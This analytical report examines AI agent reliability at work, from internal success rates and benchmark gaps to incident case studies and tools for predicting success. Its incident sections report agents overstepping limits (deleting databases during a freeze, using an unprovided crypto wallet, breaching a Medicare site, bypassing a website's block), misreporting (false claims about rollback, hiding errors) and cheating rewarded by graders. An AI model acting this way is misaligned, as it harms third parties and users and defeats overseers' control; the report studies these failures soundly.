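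Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users). Tasks with a higher success rate are not necessarily safer to delegate, because their failures may be harder to notice. Serving code that fails will often crash or run slowly, whereas an agent that misses a problem in a training run may report nothing. If researchers missed a hypothetical 80% of monitoring failures and 20% of coding failures, about 17 in 100 monitoring tasks would fail unnoticed, compared with 15 in 100 coding tasks.

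The classifier probably makes agents look somewhat better than they are. Tasks with a clear outcome tend to be easy to check, and METR found that models do better on such tasks. Failures that leave no evidence would also tend to drop out of the data or count as successes. If the classifier mistook one failure in ten for a success and never made the opposite mistake, a measured success rate of 46% would mean a true rate of 40%. OpenAI described its measurements in September as preliminary.

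### Better agents or different tasks

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave agents, so the rise from 23% to 46% does not measure improvement in the models alone. Researchers may have learned which tasks agents can do, or switched to kinds of work that are easier for agents.

A change in the mix of tasks could raise the average success rate a lot, even if agents didn't improve. Suppose agents always succeeded on 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving tasks. If researchers went from delegating only serving tasks to delegating a mix of 39% monitoring and 61% serving, the average would rise from 25% to 46%. Real work has many more categories, and a shift this extreme is unlikely. But the September post reports a notable increase in the use of agents to monitor runs, which would raise the average.

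Other changes would have lowered the success rate. Researchers were also delegating more high-level and open-ended work. Two tasks that would each take a person three hours can differ greatly in difficulty, and a researcher who trusts her agents more may give them the harder one.

The improvement was about as fast as time horizons predict. The central estimate from METR's data was that the odds of success on a task of fixed length quadruple every nine months, or grow 2.9-fold in seven months. At OpenAI, the odds grew 2.9-fold for the shorter tasks and 3.6-fold for the longer ones. The close match may be partly luck, because the mix of tasks was changing. Still, these results from work that people needed done give some support to the estimate that agents take about nine months to go from 50% to 80% reliability on a task.

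### The gap between benchmarks and real work

Internal horizons may be growing at the pace of METR's trend, but they are much shorter than the benchmark-based ones. In Naam's comparison using OpenAI's data, benchmark-based 80% horizons were 33 times as long as internal ones. The same comparison for Google gives a factor of 41, based on the model card (a developer's published summary of a model and its test results) for Gemini 4 Argon.

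Those ratios compare each company's internal results with a benchmark estimate for matching models. Naam also estimates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available at the start of September. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. If those are right, a researcher who wants an agent to succeed four times in five without her help could delegate only jobs that would take her about ten minutes.

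OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check of Naam's 12-minute figure for the 80% horizon. A logistic curve through the two October rates, with each group of tasks placed at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, gives a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 13 minutes and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. The 80% horizon is close to Naam's, but it is extrapolated to tasks much shorter than those in either group. Changing the success rate for the longer tasks by one percentage point would move it to 13 or 20 minutes.

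Critics have raised three objections, which Naam addresses in an addendum. One is that the choice of measure could exaggerate the gap, because Naam derived the benchmark horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks, instead of taking them directly from METR. Kinniment and colleagues measured a 50% horizon of 27 hours. With GPT-5's slope, that gives an 80% horizon of about 5 hours, which is 25 times Naam's figure for OpenAI instead of 133 times. At 50% success the gap shrinks to about twelvefold, which is still wide.

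Another objection is that some tasks people give agents are impossible. A researcher may ask for a fix to a bug that is really in someone else's system, or for a speed-up the hardware does not allow. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks, and people had completed most of the tasks in METR's original suite. Even a small share of impossible tasks would greatly shorten an 80% horizon. If 15% of requests were impossible, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With GPT-5's slope, its 80% horizon would shrink by more than four-fifths, but its 50% horizon by only about a third. If 20% or more were impossible, no agent could reach 80% reliability on tasks of any length.

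This is a good objection to using internal data to measure what models can do, but the data still matter for estimating harm, because people do give agents impossible tasks, usually without knowing they are impossible. Agents also have the strongest incentive to cheat on those tasks.

The third objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, so that data from those two companies understates the best models. Even if it is, its lead cannot explain why OpenAI's and Google's own models do so much worse at work than on benchmarks. Anthropic has not published comparable success rates, which Naam calls irresponsible. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

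Some of the gap comes from what counts as success. METR (2026) asked the maintainers of software projects to review code changes for 95 tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each change. The maintainers rejected many AI-written changes that had passed the benchmark's tests. They also rejected some human-written changes that had previously been accepted, and METR adjusted for this.

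Naam argues that the gap is also widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's work suggest. A curve fitted to the success rates for March also suggests it is widening. The curve gives a 50% horizon of 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of 13 minutes, so by October the 50% horizon had grown 2.6-fold while the 80% horizon had hardly changed. The 80% figures are too uncertain to establish how fast that horizon grew, but if they are roughly right, OpenAI's agents got better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones.

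On those curves, agents in March had success rates between 20% and 80% on tasks that take a human about 13 minutes to 3½ hours. In October, the range was about 16 minutes to 18 hours. Most jobs that a researcher would find worth delegating fall in the October range. An agent will always complete some of those jobs and never complete others, but a researcher who cannot tell which is which takes much the same risk as if each one were uncertain.

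### AI developers as early adopters

AI companies are among the earliest and heaviest users of their own agents. In OpenAI's research department, median use, measured by the amount of text agents generated, was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. Even the legal department's use rose 13-fold. At list prices, the median researcher used just over $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October. For researchers at the 90th percentile, it rose from over $7,000 to $23,000. Part of the dollar increase may come from a switch to more expensive models.

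The wide spread in the August figures means that even OpenAI has early adopters. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, took the figures to show that a few people were comfortable running many agents while most used them more hesitantly.

The more agents a researcher runs, the less attention she can give each one. In mid-August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. The later average was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), and over two thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents running at once. A researcher who spent all day supervising would have had about 19 minutes for each hour of agent work in August, and between 10 and 11 minutes at the later average. Some of an agent's running time needs no supervision, such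 as waiting for an experiment to finish. Even so, a researcher whose agents nearly double their output will have to check each result less thoroughly or do less of her own work.

Anthropic measures how much work it delegates to agents, not how often they succeed. By its own index, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. The index weights tasks by human working time, and Claude itself provides some of the ratings. In the formula for harm, this index is evidence about D, the share of tasks that people delegate. A more than 26-fold rise in six months would outweigh almost any plausible fall in the failure rate, so the number of failures probably rose, whether or not they harmed anyone.

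In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude finds the fault in a broken data pipeline, fixes it, tests the fix and asks an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer is in a similar position to the bookkeeper approving a batch of payments.

It is unclear how much OpenAI gains from this delegation. In a survey of 101 people there, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the best agents for three months. Such answers are weak evidence, because METR's programmers badly misjudged their own gains. Researchers OpenAI interviewed also complained about "AI slop" and the agents' judgment in research.

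In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, Grendel1209 (2026) notes that researchers' use of agents had grown roughly tenfold since July, while the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. Grendel1209 takes this as evidence against METR's conclusion that AI is substantially speeding up Anthropic's research, since OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's. A shortage of computing power could also have limited the number of experiments, as OpenAI had warned in September that it might. Each extra task may also be worth less than the last, because researchers who pay nothing for their agents have little reason to give them only the jobs they do well.

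Staff at AI developers have the newest models, understand how those models fail and can often repair the results, so they probably catch more errors than a typical customer would. They also have more ambitious work to delegate. OpenAI's success rates may therefore be lower than those of a company that uses agents only for routine jobs, and a smaller share of OpenAI's failures may go uncaught.

### Companies that let agents work unreviewed

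Some businesses seem to be growing more cautious about leaving agents unchecked. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports two surveys in which the technology publication VentureBeat asked people at companies with autonomous agents whether those agents could change live systems based on automated tests alone, without human review. The share who said their company already allowed some such changes, or was building towards it within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August.

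That headline figure includes companies that plan to allow unreviewed changes but don't yet. In August, 32% already allowed them, but only for specific low-risk agents or changes, and another 24% were building towards allowing them. The share that expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

Companies rarely reverse their engineering plans within a month, so some of the drop probably comes from who answered. A different, self-selected group of VentureBeat's readers and panel members answered each survey. August's 140 respondents included more people with the final say over AI purchases, but that does not explain the drop, because the combined share also fell within that group, from 88% to 61%. Other differences between the two samples could still have contributed.

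If the change is real, it is evidence against a simple version of the complacency argument, in which companies drop their checks as agents improve. The respondents had reason to be cautious. In the past year, 61% of the companies that test agents or other AI features before release had seen at least one pass its tests and then cause a failure that customers noticed. The share of features that fail could still be low, because a company that released 100 features, each with a 1% chance of such a failure, would have a 63% chance of seeing at least one.

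Human review does not necessarily catch failures, because reviewers may approve nearly everything, as users of Claude Code did. Still, 30% of respondents expected human review to be the area where reliability spending would grow most, compared with 21% for automated testing, which suggests that at least some of them regard review as more than a formality.

### Work whose errors are hard to see

Agents do worst when no test can settle whether their work is right, and this is also when users have the most trouble noticing. Scientific software comes close to this situation. The Decoder describes projects in which coding agents modernised research programs. One program, HART, produced plausible results overall but contained several flaws, including a correction factor with the wrong scale. In the same projects, a statistical check caught a bug missed by earlier tests, which checked only whether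 results agreed.

Errors get through even in mathematics, which is easier to check. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published a collection of results from an internal model, many of them with formal versions of the proofs. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised 14 others. Outside readers could examine these results straight away, but a wrong result that a company uses internally may have only one or two readers, and other work may depend on it before they find the mistake.

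Choosing which research to do is harder to check than writing code. Faulty code may eventually crash, but a team that follows a model's advice to pursue the weaker of two proposals is unlikely to find out that the advice was wrong. The model can give fluent reasons for its choice, the resulting project looks reasonable, and nobody learns what the rejected one would have found. Few people seem to delegate such decisions so far, since high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that OpenAI's agents produced up to August. That could change if agents generate more proposals than researchers have time to read.

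## Whether recorded incidents come from the edge of capability

OpenAI's success rates show how often its agents fail, but not how much harm the failures do. Incident reports start with the harm. To test the claim about moderate reliability against them, we can ask three questions about each case:

- Was the model marginal at the task, meaning that it could do it sometimes but not dependably?
- Did people trust it beyond its record?
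- Did the harm come from failing the task or from pursuing it in a harmful way?

If the claim is right, most bad incidents should involve a model that could only just do the task, people who trusted it too much, and harm caused by its failure. The rival view is that the gravest failures come from very capable systems. If that is right, the model should usually have been able to do the task and caused harm by how it did it.

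### Wrong answers from chatbots

New York City's chatbot for business owners is unusual because somebody measured its success rate. The city launched it in autumn 2023, promising "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages", according to THE CITY (2024). When journalists tested the bot in 2024, it gave advice that would have led businesses to break the law by taking a cut of their employees' tips or refusing cash, and it suggested that landlords could discriminate against tenants with housing vouchers. The city added disclaimers but kept the bot running, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). It took the bot down in early 2026 under a new mayor, who called it "functionally unusable".

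The city's technology office said that more than 95% of the bot's responses were accurate. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the office had not counted all the questions people asked. Counting all of them, accuracy in August 2025 was between 84.8% and 92.7%. People asked about 2,200 questions that July and August, so at those rates between 160 and 330 questions got no accurate answer.

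The bot was also inconsistent. When the auditors asked the same question about business rubbish twice, it first said it had no information, then gave a detailed answer. A user would notice a missing answer, but bad advice about tips looks the same as good advice. The case fits the claim on all three questions, although it isn't clear that any business acted on the illegal advice, so the harm may have been small.

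Invented legal citations are a similar example. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who filed a court brief in 2023 without realising that a language model had made up six of the cases cited. Models of that period could often write a passable legal argument but could not be relied on to cite real cases, so the task was probably at the edge of what the model could do. The lawyers certainly trusted it too much, since anyone can look up whether a case exists. The harm again came from the model's failure. Opposing lawyers and a judge read court filings, so this kind of error is likely to be discovered.

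### Coding agents that deleted data

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from Replit, whose platform lets people build software by describing what they want. The agent deleted the project's live database during a freeze, when no changes were allowed. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data by rolling back. According to The Stack, Replit's introductory guide described a rollback feature that covered databases, and Lemkin recovered the data.

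GPT-5's 50% time horizon in August 2025 was a little over two hours, so an agent of mid-2025 was at best marginal at a software project lasting several days. Lemkin also trusted the agent more than its record justified. According to Tom's Hardware, it had already misled him by the eighth day of the project, and he discovered the deletion on the ninth. The harm came partly from the deletion, which broke an explicit instruction and so was more than a failure to write good software, and partly from the false statement about recovery, which was only a wrong answer. Lemkin told Fortune that with more experience he would have challenged that answer, though he thought the rest would have happened anyway.

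The agent's explanation that it had panicked is weak evidence of why it ran the commands, because a model can produce a plausible but false account of its behaviour.

A worse loss followed in April 2026, when an agent in the code editor Cursor, running on Claude Opus, destroyed three months of customer data at the startup PocketOS in nine seconds. *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that the founder, Jer Crane, held Cursor and Claude Opus responsible, while many people online said it was entirely his own fault. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the agent produced an apology.

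The answers to the three questions are less certain here. In *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, a post on a programmers' community site, Smith (2026) says that the agent was doing a routine task when it found an access key, used it to reach the database, and deleted the database and its backups. If that is right, the task was probably not at the edge of the agent's ability, and the harm came from how the agent went about it. Whether Crane trusted the agent too much depends on whether he knew what it could reach. He may have trusted its coding no more than its record justified, but still left it with far more access than the job needed.

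Complacency can explain little of the PocketOS loss, because even an alert person can't review a deletion that takes nine seconds. Restricting the agent's access or keeping a backup it couldn't reach could have limited the damage.

Other deletions in 2026 had different causes. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes a technical error. A junction is a folder that points to another folder, so an agent that mishandles one can delete files somewhere else. The harm came from the agent failing at a kind of operation that most users would assume it could manage. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes a case where the main problem was access. An agent with access to a production server reportedly erased a finished season.

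OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) describes deletions that several developers attributed to the model, even though OpenAI had warned of potential risks beforehand. The source is an automatically generated summary of news reports.

### OpenAI's disclosures

OpenAI set up a public page of incidents after its agents were involved in a hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the page listed 19 cases by mid-October. Most had happened in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* that an earlier batch of six involved unreleased models in training and evaluation, and included cases of models hiding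 errors and misusing credentials.

In one case from June, which OpenAI discovered in September, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family needed to make a payment to complete a test task. It used a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. In its written reasoning, the model considered whether it had permission, then concluded that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

The best-documented case is the breach of an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents released to parliament. On June 19 an internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, was researching medical spending. It tried to get non-public data from another Australian health agency and failed. It then gained unauthorised access to the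 Medicare site and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by August 12 and emailed the agency responsible for the site on September 10, 83 days after the breach.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the site held non-sensitive statistics and that investigators did not believe the agent had accessed any personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). The direct harm therefore seems to have been small, but it fell on people who had not chosen to use the agent.

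Neither case was strictly a marginal deployment, because nobody was using the results for real work. But OpenAI did trust its agents more than their record justified, by giving them live internet access without monitoring them closely enough to notice what they did. It has since blocked that access during training and evaluation and extended its monitoring.

The harm in both cases came from pursuing the task in a harmful way. The Medicare case supports the rival view especially well because the agent tried two organisations on the same night and did damage where it was skilled enough to succeed. Its attempt on the other health agency failed and so, as far as anyone has reported, did no damage.

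### Comparing the cases

| Case | Marginal at the task? | Trusted beyond its record? | Source of the harm | Which view it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City chatbot, 2023–2026 | Yes | Yes | Failing the task | The claim |
| Brief with invented citations, 2023 | Probably | Yes | Failing the task | The claim |
| Replit database, July 2025 | Yes | Yes | Both | Mostly the claim |
| PocketOS database, April 2026 | Probably not | Unclear | Harmful pursuit | Mostly the rival view |
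| OpenAI agent and the wallet, June 2026 | Unclear | Yes, with access | Harmful pursuit | Mostly the rival view |
| OpenAI agent and the Medicare site, June 2026 | Not at research in general | Yes, with access | Harmful pursuit | The rival view |

The older cases fit the claim, while the newer ones fit the rival view. This change may reflect what people connected the models to as much as how capable the models were. Most of the older cases involve chatbots, which could only give answers, and all the newer ones involve agents, which can act. A chatbot cannot break into a website, so harmful pursuit of this kind was hardly possible in the early cases. The change is therefore weak evidence that AI has passed through the dangerous middle stage and reached a different kind of danger. Agents also still do damage by simple error, and the deletion of 48,000 files is an example.

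Several of the newer cases are also alike in that the agent met an obstacle before it did anything harmful, which fits neither view neatly. In the wallet case, the agent lacked funds. The Medicare agent had just failed to get data from another organisation. In another case that OpenAI disclosed, a government website blocked an agent's request for data on hospital beds. The agent, which OpenAI called "highly persistent", got past the controls and downloaded 24 years of the data.

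These tasks resemble the impossible programming problems on which agents often cheat, since the agents may have had no permitted way to finish. In that sense the incidents happened at or beyond the edge of what the agents could do, but more skill would not have helped. The agents that did harm got past an obstacle that would have stopped a less capable agent, and that a better-behaved agent would have left alone because it lacked permission.

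Training may have made this worse. In the hospital case, the AI model that graded the agent's work marked some responses correct and others incorrect, and did not consistently flag the unauthorised access. Forlini quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who argues that when a scoring program misses cheating, it rewards the cheating and makes it more likely next time. If so, the tendency comes from how developers grade their models and could persist however reliable the models are.

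The claim is about work that people choose to delegate, and nobody had asked the Medicare agent to break into websites. The agent succeeded in one of two attempts, so one could also say that it was at the edge of its ability to break in. But the incident would support the claim only if the claim also covered tasks that nobody delegated.

### Larger collections

Six prominent cases are too few to establish a pattern. Ibrahim and colleagues examined all 1,339 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms from AI of every kind. They used three language models to identify, from each incident's title and description, cases where people had relied on an AI system without adequate checking or supervision. All three models flagged 147 incidents, or 11%.

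The true share could be about twice as high. One of the researchers labelled a sample of 100 incidents without seeing the models' answers. The results imply that the researcher found overreliance in 26 of the 37 incidents that the models had labelled as overreliance, and in 11 of the other 63. At those rates, the whole database would contain about 310 cases of overreliance, or 23%. This estimate is rough because it relies on one person's judgment of a small sample. The paper also describes the sample as half labelled and half unlabelled, which does not match the split of 37 and 63.

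The number of overreliance incidents has grown as AI has spread, but Ibrahim and colleagues describe overreliance's share of all incidents as sustained over the decade to 2025. A stable share is not evidence for or against the claim, because it also depends on how fast other kinds of incident, such as deepfake scams, are growing. The overreliance label also records only that people trusted a system too much, which can happen whether the system is right 50% of the time or 99.9% of the time.

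METR's later collection, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, lists 44 cases in which an agent knowingly went against its user's intentions. A language model scored each case for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent went beyond its task. METR found elements of both in 25 cases. In five, the agent took steps that might have fooled the user even on a closer look. METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught all 44.

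The collection contains only harmful pursuit because METR left everything else out, so it supports the rival view less strongly than it first appears to. METR's criteria exclude cases where an agent tried to follow its instructions and failed, however much damage it did. METR took 18 of the 44 cases from its own tests, choosing the most interesting of more than 100 instances of cheating.

The rest depend heavily on what developers publish. Anthropic's reports on its own models supplied 21 cases, and 13 of those involved Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic compared to a seasoned mountaineering guide. A more capable model may overreach more often, as the comparison suggests, or Anthropic may have looked harder at that model and written more about what it found.

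Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* has the largest count, 188 cases in which AI agents did damage and no attacker was involved. Cyera sells data security, so it has a commercial reason to find many cases. The count shows that agents can cause losses without a malicious user, but the total alone doesn't show whether the agents could only just do their tasks.

### Why incident lists cannot settle the question

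An incident list leaves out the uses that went well, so readers can't tell from it whether the models are unreliable or just widely used. If a model that succeeds 99% of the time does 30 times as many tasks as one that succeeds 70% of the time, a failure picked at random is equally likely to have come from either model.

The dispute over New York's chatbot shows how much a reported failure rate depends on which uses are counted. In July and August 2025, 70 people rated the bot's answers, and 50 of those ratings were negative. The auditors reported 71% negative feedback. The city instead divided the same 50 ratings by all the bot's responses and got about 2%. The auditors were right that users who left no rating were not necessarily satisfied, but users annoyed by an answer may also be more likely to rate it.

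OpenAI is unusual in giving a rough number of runs. It found the Medicare breach in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". If that means at least two billion, its 19 disclosed cases amount to less than one in 100 million runs. That rate includes only the cases the company found and chose to disclose, and the runs were not ordinary use.

Measuring total harm doesn't require a count of uses, but it does require a complete list of harms, and existing lists leave out most small ones. The AI Incident Database notes that the OECD's incident monitor gathers its cases from news sources, which would report a deleted company database but not a wrong invoice. If 100,000 errors of $10 each and one disaster of $1 million both happened, a list based on the news would include only the disaster and miss half the harm. Such a list therefore hides the harm that the claim predicts, a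 large number of ordinary mistakes that people notice too late or never notice.

Severe incidents can go unrecorded too. OpenAI learned of most of its cases only by searching old runs, and a developer that never searches will have nothing to disclose. METR also warns that its own collection could be missing much more serious incidents that companies kept to themselves or failed to catch. Comparing developers by the number of incidents they report would therefore penalise those that search hardest.

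Even a complete list of incidents would not show whether a model could only just do its task, because almost nobody records how often the model succeeds at it. Among the six cases, only the chatbot has a published success rate. The auditors calculated it about two years after the launch, and the city disputed it. For the other five, we have to guess from how capable models were at the time.

The guess matters most for the deletions. If Replit's agent would have wrecked one in five projects like Lemkin's, it was a mediocre system that he trusted too much. If it would have wrecked one in 10,000, it was dependable but had a rare and serious fault, and the case fits the rival view. The incident is consistent with either. A developer could test this by running the same model many times on a copy of the project. A few hundred runs would easily reveal a one-in-five fault, but probably not a one-in-10,000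 fault.

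## How developers and users can recognise a marginal deployment

Running an agent hundreds of times on a copy of the real work is the surest way to learn whether it can do that work dependably, but few users will pay for that. A user can get cheaper evidence by asking the model how likely it is to succeed, or by using a statistical tool that predicts success from the features of the task. If she is still in doubt, she can run a small trial. Once she starts delegating, a record of her corrections to the model's work can help her check whether she was right to delegate it.

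### Asking the model

Asking a model whether it can do a task takes little effort, but models tend to overestimate their chances of success. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, had models estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting them. Every model's estimates were too high on average. Most models were better than chance at telling the tasks they could do from the ones they couldn't, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this, with the exception of Anthropic's Claude models.

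Barkan and colleagues then offered each model nine coding jobs in a row, paying $1 for each success and charging $1 for each failure. They chose the jobs so that the model could do about half of them. A model that took every job would break even on average, and one that took only the jobs it could do would earn an average of 50 cents per job offered. After a few failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half the jobs, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting about as many as before and made roughly nothing. The researchers found that all the models chose sensibly given their own estimates of their chances of success, so the bad decisions came from estimates that were too high.

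Models are also overconfident about finished work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), each of three models reviewed its own code for 100 difficult programming tasks. GPT-5.2 Codex estimated, on average, a 73% chance that its code was right, when the true rate was 35%. Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77% against a true 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61% against 27%.

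A user with some past results can correct for a steady bias in a model's stated confidence. For GPT-5.2 Codex, a standard statistical correction reduced the calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and actual success) from 0.42 to 0.01. But the correction doesn't help her identify which results to check. That depends on discrimination, which measures how well the confidence scores separate successes from failures. The three models scored between 0.51 and 0.58, and guessing would score 0.5. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs seemed to help two of the models, and Claude's score rose to 0.64, but with only 100 tasks the improvement could be due to chance.

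Asking models from several companies to predict task outcomes did not produce reliable predictions. Before any work began, all three models predicted the same outcome on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and its user checks only the 20% of results with the lowest confidence scores. If the confidence scores for successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width, the user will catch about 35% of the failures when discrimination is 0.64, and about 66% when it is 0.85. Checking 20% of the results at random would catch 20% of the failures.

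*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on long web searches. The agents' confidence at the final step separated right answers from wrong ones with an average score of 0.85. Halfway through a search, no measure of confidence scored above 0.60. The agents kept changing direction, more than eight times per search on one benchmark, so their early confidence often concerned a line of search that they later dropped. The paper recommends letting the agent finish and starting again if its final confidence is low.

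It is unclear why confidence worked so much better for searches than for code, but a likely reason is that a search answer has to fit several clues. A failed search therefore often ends with an obvious mismatch, while faulty code can look complete.

A confidence measure can also earn a high discrimination score by reflecting how hard each task is, without showing whether a particular run will succeed. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two programming tasks, one that an agent solved nine times in ten and one that it solved once in ten. A predictor that gives each task its known failure rate scores 0.90 over all 20 runs, although it cannot distinguish successful runs from failed runs of the same task. When the researchers compared runs of the same task by the same model, early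 warnings of failure scored only 0.50 to 0.55. Stopping runs early would have been worthwhile only if the warnings had scored about 0.84 to 0.93.

This is a problem for anyone who hopes to stop a failing agent in time, but less so for someone deciding whether to delegate a task at all. That person needs to know how hard the task is for the model, which is what predictors capture.

Training can improve a model's estimates of whether it will succeed at a task. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small model for confidence scores that matched the outcomes of its attempts at simulated household tasks. The training reduced its calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without making it worse at the tasks. From the first step, the trained model gave lower scores to tasks it would fail, but its scores were much less good at separating good and bad attempts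 at the same task. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) predicted success from the internal signals of two small coding models instead of their stated confidence. Its scores for discrimination, or how well the predictions separated successes from failures, were between 0.65 and 0.84. A commercial model's developer can see those signals, but its customers usually cannot.

A user without such tools can at least ask a model whether it can do the task, then ask again about a slightly different version to see if the answer changes. In *Mirage of Mastery* (2025), slight changes to a task led models, more than 45% of the time, to reverse their judgment of whether they could do it.

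### Predicting success from the task

People are not very good at this kind of prediction either. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) reports that in an earlier test, people did only slightly better than guessing when they predicted which questions GPT-4 would get right. Several groups have therefore built statistical predictors.

The best-known method for predicting whether a model will succeed at a task is ADeLe, which Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) introduced in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. A language model rates how much a task demands on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of social science, from 0 to 5 or more. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. A model with an ability of 2 on one scale will probably fail a task that demands 4 on that scale,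 even if its other abilities exceed the task's demands. To make actual predictions, the researchers trained a classifier on each model's past results.

Tests of ADeLe covered 15 models, up to OpenAI's o1. Average discrimination was 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on unfamiliar tasks, and 0.75 on entire benchmarks the classifier had not seen. Someone whose work is unusual should expect a figure closer to 0.75.

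Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article by the company that helped develop the method, gives a more impressive figure of about 88% accuracy for predictions about GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. That figure may be the discrimination score, which was 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks. If it is accuracy, it should be compared with the 71% that someone would have scored for GPT-4o by always predicting success.

Pacchiardi and colleagues got much weaker results. They paired 41 models with 12 simple predictors. Most pairs did about as well as chance, and the best scored near 0.7. They also measured the share of questions a user could accept while keeping the model's accuracy above a chosen level. That share dropped sharply when they raised the level from 80% to 90%, and was close to zero above 95%. It was lower still on a benchmark the predictors had not seen.

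ADeLe's scales are better than these simple predictors, but they explain only part of the difference. A simple text-based predictor that the ADeLe researchers tried for comparison scored 0.81 on their questions, which came from 20 benchmarks of very different difficulty. It is easier to tell a hard benchmark from an easy one than to tell hard questions from easy ones within a single exam. A bookkeeper's invoices are probably more like the single exam, so a predictor could help her decide whether to delegate invoices or tax planning, but it might be little help in choosing which invoices to delegate.

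Most of this work concerns questions and answers. For coding agents, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, use a formula from the theory of school tests:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + s − d))

Here a is the language model's ability, s is the contribution of the software that connects it to its tools, and d is the task's difficulty. If a + s equals d, the agent has an even chance of success. For an 80% chance, a + s must exceed d by about 1.4, and for 99%, by about 4.6. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues estimate d from the task description, the existing code, the tests and a correct solution. They report that this method's discrimination on new tasks was 0.84, but 0.79 when it used only the description. The second figure is more relevant to users, who would not delegate a task if they already had a correct solution.

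### Trial runs

A user learns more from a trial on her own work than from any of these predictions, but a small trial can show only that a model is bad. If a model fails with probability f on each run, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ, which drops below 5% when n reaches about 3/f. After n runs without a failure, she can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

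| Success rate to be shown | Runs needed if none fail | Runs needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

A model has to be much more reliable than the target to be likely to pass such a test. One that succeeds exactly 99% of the time has only a 5% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure, while one that succeeds 99.9% of the time has a 74% chance.

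Running an agent is cheap compared with having experts check its results. Ge and colleagues put the cost of running an agent on the 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified at $350 to $500, so 300 attempts would cost at most $300. In OpenAI's GDPval, an expert's review cost $86 on average. At that price, checking 300 results would cost about $26,000, and checking 3,000 would cost about $258,000. Trials are therefore most practical for work that a program can check, which is also the work where uncaught failures are least likely.

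The rule assumes that each run is a fresh sample of the work she means to delegate, so running 30 invoices ten times each does not count as 300 runs. An assistant that always succeeds on some invoices and always fails on others may get those 30 right every time and still fail on up to about one in ten of the invoices she hasn't tried.

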